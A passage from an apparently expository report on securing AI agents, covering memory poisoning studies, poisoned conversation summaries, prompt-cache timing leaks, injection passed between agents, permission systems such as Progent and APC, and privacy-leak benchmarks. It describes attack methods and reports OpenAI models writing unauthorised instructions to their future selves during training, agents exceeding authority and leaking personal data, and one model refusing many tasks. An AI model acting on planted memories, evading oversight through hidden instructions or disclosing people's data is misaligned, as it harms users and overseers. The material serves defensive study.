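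The owner's protection should not depend on whether the model mentions a change to its memory. The harness carries out the memory write, so it can display a notice whenever the memory changes. That would help an owner who is present, but if the agent works overnight, she would find a list of changes in the morning and might approve it without reading it.

### How often stored poison takes effect

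A false memory has no effect until a later session retrieves it and the model acts on it. Three controlled studies measured these steps separately. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems, the programs that store and search an agent's notes, and kept the model fixed in its main experiments. Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes.

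| Study | Design | Poison stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 700 pairs of a document and a false memory | 6.5% to 99.8%, depending on model and goal | On related requests, 41% to 74% of all attempts in conversations and 3% to 66% in agents' tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions, with one poisoned tool result in the first | 98% to 99% in four systems, 61% in the fifth | 8% to 21% of all later tasks |
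| Dash and colleagues | 3,240 cases with six kinds of attack | 34% on OpenClaw, 67% on Hermes | 17% and 65% of the stored cases |

The last column varies so much partly because the studies measured different things. Pulipaka and colleagues chose requests related to the false memory for half of their later sessions. A program that selects relevant memories retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, relevant or not. A poisoned memory about suppliers may therefore go unused for months and then work almost every time the employee asks about suppliers, which suits an attacker with a particular goal.

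The memory system also makes a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. Graphiti, one of the five that Yang and colleagues tested, stored the poison in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks. Its search returns facts about how things are related, and in one run the researchers inspected, the instruction was missing from those facts even though the full record contained it. Hermes loads its saved memories into the system text at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues tested both with the same underlying model. Multiplying the two rates they report for each kind of attack, and then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

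Most runs began with an empty memory, where a poisoned note competes with few others. To test a well-used memory, Yang and colleagues filled it with about 50 ordinary conversations before a series of tasks in several domains. The poison affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. But runs had about 21 later tasks on average, and in Memora, the worst-affected system, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. The attacker never succeeded in Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable systems when its memory started empty.

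Deleting a poisoned memory may not be enough, because an agent that has acted on it can save a record of what it did. This creates a second copy of the poison with no link to the web page or email it came from. In A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poison retrieved one of these copies, usually along with the original. When the researchers had another model refine the poisoned text for each memory system, such copies became more common and the share of affected tasks rose to between 9% and 46%.

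Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on live products. They planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. They used attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products, but not how common it is.

### Why filters miss false memories

A filter can try to detect the order that an ordinary injection has to contain, but a false memory can be a plain statement, such as a claim that company policy allows a certain website to ask for passwords. Dash and colleagues tested four defences built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with command-like wording or other visible signs, but only 42.5% of those written as ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting the defences did little to raise overall detection rates.

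Instructing a model not to save memories from outside content is a weak defense. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write system text with this instruction. In one set of tests on Kimi K2.6, the text cut the storage rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose back to 64.6% once the attacker could read the text and adapt to it.

The software around the model seems to matter as much as the model does. GPT-5.5 stored almost every false memory in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Even in the more permissive set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly resistant to false memories meant to trigger actions, so training also plays a part.

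The source of a false fact might reveal that it is false even when the wording doesn't. An agent should treat a policy statement from the personnel department differently from the same sentence on an unknown website, but it can do so only if the source is stored with the note. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for this in current systems. The harness could at least record which sources were in the context window when the model wrote the note, much as Copilot keeps track of sensitivity labels, but it could not tell which of them the note came from. In most office sessions the assistant opens an outside email, and memories from those sessions would be of doubtful origin.

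### Summaries of long tasks

Conversation summaries have the same weakness, and they take effect sooner because they enter the next context window within seconds. Attacks aimed at the summarization step inserted malicious content into long-term memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes, the highest rate Dash and colleagues measured for any kind of attack. Summarization prompts usually include no instruction to separate what the user said from what came from a web page.

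Bad instructions can enter a summary without any attacker. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during training some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries that carry a long task across a reset of the context window. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and that at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. These cases arose in training, and 27 is a small number for a process that can produce so much text, but they undermine the assumption that a harness can accept a summary as the trusted state of the task. A harness that does so has no check between a model and its own later context, and Popular AI argues for a security boundary there.

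### Caches shared between customers

A prompt cache leaks information through response times. It does not add anyone else's text to the context window, so an attacker cannot use it to give the model instructions.

For each token, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, a server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once, store them in a KV cache, and reuse them for the second request. This avoids considerable computation in a product like the office assistant, where every request starts with the same system text and tool descriptions.

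A request that matches the cache also gets its first word of output sooner. Suppose a provider keeps one cache for all its customers, and a rival suspects that the software company has been asking an AI about a particular contract. The rival sends the opening of that contract to the same provider and times the response. An unusually fast response means somebody has recently sent the same text. The timing doesn't identify the sender, but if the contract names both parties, the rival will have little doubt about who it was.

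Matching from the beginning makes unknown text easier to guess, because an attacker may be able to confirm it one piece at a time. If a six-digit code follows a known sentence, an attacker who could confirm each digit separately would need at most 60 guesses, compared with up to a million for one who could test only complete codes. Real caches compare tokens or blocks of tokens rather than digits, and response times vary for other reasons, so the actual effort lies somewhere between the two. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three published attacks that reconstructed other users' prompts with a 100% success rate.

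Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used statistical tests on response times to check whether one user's text sped up another user's requests. They detected caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The response times also revealed what type of network OpenAI's embedding model uses, which the company had not made public.

This happens because the server looks up an entry by a key calculated from the tokens alone, so identical text from two customers gives the same key. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes calculating the key from both the tokens and a secret value tied to the authenticated customer. The same contract then has a different key for each customer, so the rival's request can't match the company's entry.

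*Mirage* (2026) notes that giving each user a separate cache ends timing leaks between users but stops the system from reusing work on text they have in common. Some systems try to recover part of this reuse by sharing only entries that a detector considers harmless, but the protection then depends on the detector's accuracy. A cache for each company is a reasonable compromise for the office assistant, since all of a company's employees use the same system text. It would still let an employee test whether a colleague in the personnel department had sent a particular letter.

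Keeping customers' caches separate also depends on the provider knowing who its customers are. Many developers reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. If the gateway uses one account for everybody, even a provider that separates caches by account may put all the gateway's users into one cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) raises this possibility for OpenRouter, a widely used gateway. Unlike a poisoned memory, a shared cache can be fixed completely with ordinary code, provided that every service along the way passes on the customer's identity.

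### When one agent gives another a task

For large tasks, a main agent often divides the work among subagents, each of which starts with its own context window. The harness may put the main agent's message to a subagent under the user role, because requests normally go there.

Suppose the support employee asks the office assistant to answer the day's forum questions. The main agent processes the posts, decides that one requires a customer's record, and writes a short task for a subagent with access to the customer database. If a stranger's post influenced the wording of that task, the subagent receives the stranger's idea as a request from the user. The subagent is trained to distrust orders in tool results, but this order doesn't arrive in a tool result. A user who pastes text at least chooses what to paste, but here the employee has never seen the task sent on her authority.

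*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports that coding harnesses can lose track of where text came from when they rebuild a context, and that attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average once outsiders' text carried the user's role label.

An easy partial fix would be to give messages between agents a separate role, since the harness can identify which messages an agent wrote. Deciding how to rank that role is harder. If it ranks with the user, a stranger's text still gains authority when an agent passes it on. If it ranks with tool results, a subagent that follows its training will treat the task as information and do nothing. The right rank depends on what the main agent had processed before it wrote the message, which a fixed label cannot express.

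Apart from He and colleagues, few researchers have measured how far agents trust one another. *MemPoison* (2026) offers indirect evidence from tests of ten agents without defences. The agents completed between 91% and 97% of tasks correctly before their memories were poisoned, but afterwards between 55% and 67% of their responses shifted towards the attacker's target. Poisoned memories corrupted responses more often when they came through another agent or a tool result than when they came from user input. This is consistent with agents accepting each other's reports too readily, but the study did not measure how they respond to live requests from other agents.

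Surveys confirm that the evidence is thin. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on literature from 2022 to 2025, rates defences for individual models as well established but work on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and finds no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance. It lists memory and multi-agent systems among the open problems. Many figures exist for how often models obey instructions injected into a web page, but far fewer for injections that reach a subagent through another agent's message, and those of He and colleagues cover only coding harnesses.

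In the meantime, a harness can preserve more of the record by giving the subagent the original forum posts as tool results instead of having the main agent retell them. The posts would then keep their low rank. But the main agent would still write the request itself, after processing everything the strangers had posted.

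## Access control when an agent acts for a user

A subagent that fetches a customer's record because of a stranger's forum post uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers encountered this problem long before language models existed, and they call such a program a confused deputy.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

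The compiler had authority from two sources. The company let it write statistics, and the customer let it write to the customer's own files. When the compiler tried to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted any file that either authority covered. Checking file names would not have worked, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and nobody could list every sensitive file in advance. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

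Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references to objects, combined with the right to use them. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer passes it a capability for the output file. A customer can't pass a capability for the billing file without having one. The compiler no longer needs a general right to write in the system directory, so it has no extra authority for a customer to misuse.

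### Why a model makes this harder

A request to the compiler has a fixed place for the output file, and the compiler always uses the capability in that place for the same purpose. But the support employee's request to answer the day's open questions names no posts, records or files, so something has to work out which capabilities the task needs. If the model does this after reading the forum, a stranger can influence the choice. If software does it beforehand from the employee's words alone, it may leave out a record that the task turns out to need.

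Capabilities limit which resources a hijacked agent can reach, but not how it combines them. The compiler's code determined what went into which file, whereas a model chooses where data goes based on everything in its context window. An agent with only the capabilities its task needs may therefore still put a customer's record in a forum reply.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Companies can give an agent permissions in three main ways. The agent can use a service account, which belongs to a program and is shared by all the agent's users. It can inherit all the rights of the person using it. Or it can receive short-lived permissions for one task, usually through a token, which is a piece of data that proves to a service what its holder may do.

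| | Shared service account | All of the user's rights | Short-lived grant for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log records | The assistant's account, but not who asked | The employee, even for actions she never requested | The agent, the employee and the task, if the issuing system records all three |
| What a hijacked agent can reach | Everything the account can reach for any user | Everything the employee can reach | Only what the grant covers |
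| How an administrator revokes it | Disables the account, which stops the assistant for everyone | Cancels the assistant's tokens, if they are separate from the employee's own login | Cancels the grant or lets it expire, without affecting other tasks |

An assistant that runs under a shared service account recreates Tymshare's problem. If that account can open the salary files, an employee who can't open them can ask the assistant for their contents. Giving the assistant the user's own rights instead prevents this, but it exposes everything the employee can open to an attacker who hijacks the assistant, as the attacks on Copilot showed. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hijacked coding agent that has all its developer's rights. The agent leaks passwords and deletes the project's history, while only ordinary-looking tool calls appear in the log.

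Giving the agent its own identity makes the log more useful. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, notes that an extension of OAuth can already record a chain of parties, such as an agent acting for an employee. But the extension does not reduce permissions at each hand-off or take account of what the agent has already done. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) has the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, attach a number identifying the caller to every tool call. The agent can't change this number, so the tool records the true caller even if a hijacked agent claims to be another one. Neither method records whose text led the agent to make the call.

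### Forty thousand files, of which the task needs three

Suppose an employee can open 40,000 files, 200 of them confidential, and asks an AI assistant to compare a customer's contract with two price lists. The task needs only three files, but if the assistant has all her permissions, an attacker who hijacks it can leak any of the 40,000, including all 200 confidential ones. If the assistant can open only the three files it needs, the attacker can leak at most those three. If it uses a service account that can open all 500,000 of the company's files, the attacker can also leak files the employee isn't allowed to open.

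Somebody has to identify the three files first, and the employee may know only that the contract exists. A search program outside the model can use her permissions to search all 40,000 files and grant the agent access to the best matches. If it returns ten, the agent gets seven files it doesn't need, which is still a very small excess. Granting access to a folder of 250 files would give it 247 it doesn't need.

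The number of searches also needs a limit. Each search can add ten files to the agent's grant, so 4,000 searches with no overlap would cover every file. With a limit of five searches, the agent can reach at most 50 files. The grant still doesn't protect the contract itself, because the task requires access to it. If the agent can also send email, an attacker may still obtain the contract.

### Roles made for people

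A role contains every permission a job might require over months. An employee uses only a few at a time and has some idea why she is using each one, but a hijacked agent with the same role can use any of them at any moment. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that companies settled for roles because they could not set permissions separately for everything a person did. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose permissions before the agent starts.

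Noyan tested this with 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each of the company's 15 permissions counted for one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all of them scored 31. Limiting each agent to its department's role cut the score by 27.9%, to about 22. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions for each task cut it by 84.4% in total, to about 5.

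The extra restriction also interfered with work. In 21% of the 100 test tasks, the model withheld at least one permission that the task needed. Noyan had set a limit of 10% in advance for a usable system, and no version met both that limit and the required precision. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld needed permissions in only 11% of tasks at the main setting, but it granted more unnecessary ones. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it counts needed permissions that the model wrongly removed. Still, the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is large enough to show that a department's role is a poor guide to what a single task needs.

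### A permission that was right at the first step

An agent can still have access to a document after its user has lost it. Suppose the assistant gets a one-hour token at 2 p.m. to find a contract, read it, check the prices, draft a summary and email it to the customer with the contract attached. At 2:10 the legal department removes the employee's access to the contract. At 2:20 the assistant opens the contract again to attach it. A service that checks only the token will allow this. Checking the employee's current permissions at every call would prevent it but takes longer, as in document search. With five-minute tokens, the removal would take effect within five minutes, but the assistant would need twelve renewals an hour.

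Checking an agent's current permissions does not help when the permissions stay the same but the situation changes. At the first step, permission to send email is fairly safe because the context window holds little beyond the employee's request. By the fifth, it also holds a confidential contract and perhaps a stranger's message. Muruaga points out that ordinary access control evaluates each request by itself, so a token that allows reading documents and sending email cannot forbid doing one after the other.

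Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), keeps a record of what the agent has done in the session and refuses prohibited combinations. It describes a set of permissions by the resources *R*, types of action *A* and classes of data *D* that it allows, and the combinations *X* that it prohibits. When an agent with permissions *S*₁ gives a task to a subagent whose role allows *S*₂, the subagent gets

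*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The subagent can therefore use only what both sets allow, and every prohibition in either set applies to it. Software outside the model calculates these permissions, so a hijacked main agent cannot give a subagent more access than it has itself.

The protection depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, APC stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Some tasks also need a prohibited pair. For example, an employee who wants to send information from an internal file to a customer needs the rule lifted for that session, and an attacker can then use the same pair. The record also covers only one session, so APC doesn't stop an attack that reads data in one session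 and sends it in another. This gap is serious for assistants with long-term memory.

### Permissions that follow the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets permissions change during a task. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read email and post there. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, which would require permission to send email. Both the legitimate and the malicious requests for more permissions arrive as text in a tool result.

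Progent has a language model write the agent's permissions from the user's request and propose changes after tool calls. The permissions cover arguments as well as tools, so they can let the agent send Slack messages to only one person. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks each proposed change. The change takes effect automatically only if the new permissions allow no tool calls that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval, so a fooled model can't secretly give the agent new permissions.

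On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data an agent's tools return, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But in this test Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore depends on the language model having written good policies, not on the solver's guarantee. The initial policies alone cut the rate to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that an attacker's text in a tool result may lead the update step to loosen the restrictions. The solver detects such a change, but that helps only if somebody then refuses it.

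Alhindi enforces permissions in the operating system kernel, using seL4, a small kernel that researchers have mathematically proved correct for certain configurations. Each agent and tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent needs a capability for every function it calls. When the agent had capabilities only for the functions each task needed, 7% of attacks on two parts of AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 48% when it could call every function. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls to functions for which the agent had no capability.

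Every attack that still worked used only functions the task needed. About half of them sent money to the attacker through the same function the agent needed to pay the user's bill, because the capability did not specify a recipient. Progent's rules on arguments could stop some of these payments. Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's reference solution, which is a best case. The tests ran on an emulated machine that the proofs do not cover.

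| System | What it restricts | Attack success, without and with the system | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | Tools and their arguments | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change reported |
| seL4 capabilities (Alhindi) | Functions | 48% and 7% | From 68% to 58% without an attack, from 46% to 43% under attack |
| APC (Muruaga) | Actions, resources and combinations of actions | 75–100% and 0%, for data theft | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points lower |

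The systems ran on different models and faced different versions of the attacks, so the table doesn't rank them. Their effect on ordinary work is also less certain than their effect on attacks. The drop Alhindi measured, from 68% to 58%, was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real effect. Muruaga found that Progent with hand-written policies completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks under attack, compared with 68.8% and 96.2% without a defence. A company should probably expect to lose up to a tenth of its tasks, or to need people to finish them.

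Training can lead an agent to use fewer permissions without external enforcement. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and cut the rate at which it exceeded its authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend such training only as an extra layer, since it does not replace permission checks or sandboxes.

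Restricting each agent separately can still leave a team of agents with too much power. Alhindi built a team of five agents that paid suppliers' invoices, and each agent followed Meta's Rule of Two. A malicious note in a supplier's email still passed from one agent to the next, and in 7 of 40 runs the team changed the supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program that extracted four fields from each invoice. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent.

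### When a person has to approve

Progent, APC and the Rule of Two all leave some decisions to a person. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which suggests that a user would not face constant requests. When a careful reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion of it, the attack success rate fell to 0%.

That figure is weak evidence about real employees, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. They also simulated a user who approved everything. In Muruaga's experiment, simulated approval recovered 5.3 percentage points of lost task completion. These experiments show what approval could achieve, but they did not measure how reliably people review requests.

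Progent's perfect and careless reviewers differed by only one percentage point, since the policy-writing model had already stopped most attacks. A reviewer would matter more against an attacker who could regularly fool that model, but she would also have to stay alert for a long time. If she sees 20 requests a day and one in 2,000 is malicious, she meets a malicious one about every hundred working days, after approving about 2,000 harmless ones.

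An approval request that names only the action, such as sending email, gives the user almost nothing to judge, because many legitimate tasks require that action. The harness could show the tool call's arguments, as the Model Context Protocol already recommends, along with the outside message that the agent read just before asking. The user could then compare the request with her original instructions.

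### Permission to edit an agent

Anyone who can edit an agent's instructions and tools can control how it uses its permissions. Suppose a contractor may open 500 files and may also edit an office assistant that 300 employees use, which runs with the permissions of whoever is using it. The contractor can add an instruction to copy certain documents to a shared folder. When an employee next uses the assistant, it can copy any of those documents that she may open. The contractor can therefore reach his own 500 files plus everything that any of the 300 users can open, although his listed permissions show only the 500 files and the right to edit one agent.

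Security researchers reported problems of this kind on two large platforms in July 2026. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a single edit permission was enough to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. Eleven days later, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers could use OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents to create malicious ones, starting from a single phishing link. An attacker could begin without edit permission by deceiving someone who used the tool.

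Limiting an agent's permissions to one task reduces the damage an attacker can do, provided the attacker can't change those permissions. Alhindi tested an attacker who ran his own code in place of the agent. With every function available, the attack succeeded in 248 of 249 cases, and task-specific capabilities stopped 181 of those 248, or 73%. The test assumed that the attacker could not change the file defining the capabilities, and the design depends on whoever writes that file being trustworthy.

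A company should therefore not let the same person edit both an agent's instructions and its permissions, and should have a second person review changes to either, as programmers do with code. It should also count the right to edit an agent as access to everything the agent can reach. Otherwise an access review will overlook people like the contractor.

### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how companies should identify agents and control their permissions. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600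 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions.

By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments but was still collecting feedback and had not yet released a draft project description, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. (The page now calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October.

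On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. Short-lived grants depend on all three steps, so companies can use the guidelines before NIST has settled what an agent's identity should contain.

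## Purpose limitation and data minimisation on a shared platform

A permission specifies who may read a file, but not why. An agent with carefully limited permissions can therefore still use personal data for the wrong purpose. Data-protection law restricts such use through its rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation. A general assistant makes both rules harder to follow, even if nobody attacks it.

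### A purpose that arrives with the request

When a company collects customer data, it has to tell customers what the data is for. But an office assistant that uses the data has no particular purpose until an employee types a request, usually months later. A payroll program, by contrast, has a single purpose, which its developers built in before it held anyone's salary.

The company could declare a purpose broad enough to cover any request. Hahn and Alva (2026) object in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that a phrase such as "assist the user" can become permission to do nearly anything. The company could instead treat each request as its own purpose, but an agent may go beyond the request while it works.

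In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The assistant sends the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service and uses a translation service outside the European Economic Area for an Italian phrase. It also finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes and adds the label "endocrinology" in the mailbox to help sort later messages. While carrying out a scheduling task, the assistant has made an inference about someone's health, which the GDPR prohibits unless a special condition such as explicit consent applies. The user never asked for the label and may not notice it.

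### One rescheduled training session

Suppose a customer of the software company writes to move a training session from the 9th to the 23rd. She says she is having an operation and that she found the trainer impatient last time. The support employee asks the office assistant to tell the trainer, who works for another firm, about the new date. The assistant searches the mailbox, the customer records and the shared files, then sends a message.

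| Data | Needed? | Fetched? | In the message to the trainer? | Where copies remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, booking reference, old and new dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chat history, log, both firms' mailboxes |
| Trainer's email address | Yes | Yes, from a timetable in the shared files | Only as the address | Chat history, log, both firms' mailboxes |
| The operation | No | Yes, in the customer's email | If the model includes it | Chat history, log, perhaps a saved memory |
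| The complaint about the trainer | No | Yes, in the same email | If the model includes it | Chat history, log, perhaps a saved memory |
| 38 other fields in the customer's record | No | Yes, because the tool returns all 40 fields | Unlikely | Chat history, log |
| Twelve other customers' bookings | No | Yes, in the same timetable | Unlikely | Chat history, log |

The assistant has processed data about thirteen customers to move one session. A developer can easily remove some of the excess by changing the records tool to return only the fields a request names. The timetable is harder, because the indexing program would have to detect that each row concerns a different person and store the rows separately. The email is hardest, because the customer mentions the date and the operation in one sentence. Separating them requires interpreting the sentence, so the model has to process the operation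 in order to leave it out.

Search collects too much for a similar reason. Nobody knows which passage holds the answer until a person or program has read it. An employee looking for the trainer's address would also see the other bookings but would not normally copy them, whereas the harness logs everything it fetches.

These copies remain even if the message to the trainer is perfect. Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* advises companies to delete session data automatically and to keep anything they must retain longer for a short, documented period, often 30 days. If the customer later asks for her data to be erased, the company has to find the log entries and the saved memory as well as the original email, and the memory may not record which email it came from.

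Suppose a sales manager, who can also open the support mailbox, asks the assistant which customers are least likely to renew. The assistant finds this customer's mention of her operation and puts her near the top of the list. Every access check passes because the manager is allowed to read the mailbox. But the customer mentioned her operation in order to change a date, and the company would struggle to argue that a sales forecast is compatible with that purpose. Without the assistant, the manager would have had to read through the mailbox or request an export. Because he typed one sentence and saw only a ranking, he may not know that he has used health data.

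### Judging a flow by its context

The complaint about the trainer would not appear on most lists of sensitive data. The support manager should probably hear about it, but the trainer should not learn of it from a message about dates. Helen Nissenbaum designed her theory of contextual integrity (2004) for such cases. The theory holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) illustrates this with medical data, which a patient expects to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

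The theory describes each flow of information by five features, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists as the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information and the "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the condition attached to the transfer, such as confidentiality or consent. When the customer tells the support employee about her operation, all five features suit the situation. If the assistant passes the same fact to the trainer, the flow is no longer appropriate because the recipient has changed.

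A small change in the facts can alter the answer. If the customer will be on crutches and the session is in person, the trainer needs to know that she can't use stairs, but still doesn't need to know why. A sensitivity label on the email can't reflect this difference, because the label is the same in both cases.

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) argue in *CA-CI* that the five features can miss a change of use. In their example, employees use an internal assistant to summarise meetings and draft emails, and a small group in the company keeps the records for security monitoring. The same group later uses the records to infer employees' skills and estimate their productivity. The five features may not register this change, because no new person sends or receives anything and the type of data appears the same. They propose adding purpose as a sixth feature. This would also catch the sales forecast,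 which the other five could miss because the manager could already read the mailbox.

### Leaks without an attacker

Several research teams have tested whether agents disclose only what a task needs. Everyone in these experiments is honest, unlike in the attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Rovo. The researchers mix facts the task needs with facts it doesn't, make an ordinary request and check what the agent passes on.

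A filter for injected instructions would find nothing in such a test, and blocking outgoing messages would defeat the purpose of the task. The two problems are still connected, because anything an agent fetches unnecessarily is also available to an attacker whose text reaches the context window. *GapLeak* (2026), an attack study, adds that minimisation narrows what an agent is authorised to use but leaves more sensitive sources within its reach.

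*PrivacyLens* (2024) was an early test of what models disclose when they carry out tasks. A GPT-4 agent completed each task up to the last step, and the model under test performed only that step, so the results do not show what information other models would have fetched. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks, using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change using information from a chat. The chat also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence, and the agent included this in its comment.

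Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked models directly whether particular disclosures would be appropriate. The models were more careful in their answers than in their actions, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching an agent work. One weakness of *AgentDAM*, as *PrivacyFlow* points out, is that it counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who receives it.

Later tests take the recipient into account. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave a model an average of 147 remembered facts about each of ten invented people and asked it to write to doctors, employers, landlords and others on their behalf. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested agents on six simulated personal applications. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one of its tasks,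 a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager details of the candidate's background check.

| Study | Size | What counts as a leak | Range across models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 tasks | The agent uses a sensitive fact that the task does not need | 12% to 46% of tasks |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 10 people, about 45 tasks each | In five runs of every task, the model reveals a fact at least once where it should not | 14.8% to 69.1% of facts |
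| Goel and Gurevych | 117 scenarios, 15 agents | The output contains at least one prohibited item | 13.7% to 98.3% of scenarios |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks, 12 agents | At least one protected fact reaches someone who should not have it | 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks |

The highest rates come from tests designed to produce leaks, not from ordinary work. Goel and Gurevych used a search program that favoured scenarios in which other agents had completed the task and leaked something. They advise readers to use the rates to compare agents, not to estimate the risk in practice. Guo and colleagues went further and rewrote their requests to invite disclosure, for example by asking for a self-contained message. They also kept only the tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked.

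A company that chooses an agent by how many tasks it completes will learn little about how often it leaks information. In Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the necessary information 96.6% of the time but leaked in 98.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the necessary information in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused or avoided 41.9% of the scenarios and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

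The harness also affects how often a model leaks. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in OpenClaw and 45.0% in OpenAI's own harness.

Agents also protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also leaked relatively few medical facts. The assistant might therefore not mention the customer's operation to the trainer but still tell him that she found him impatient. This suggests that models have learned which types of data people usually consider sensitive, but are less able to judge whether a particular recipient should have a particular fact.

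### How leaks add up

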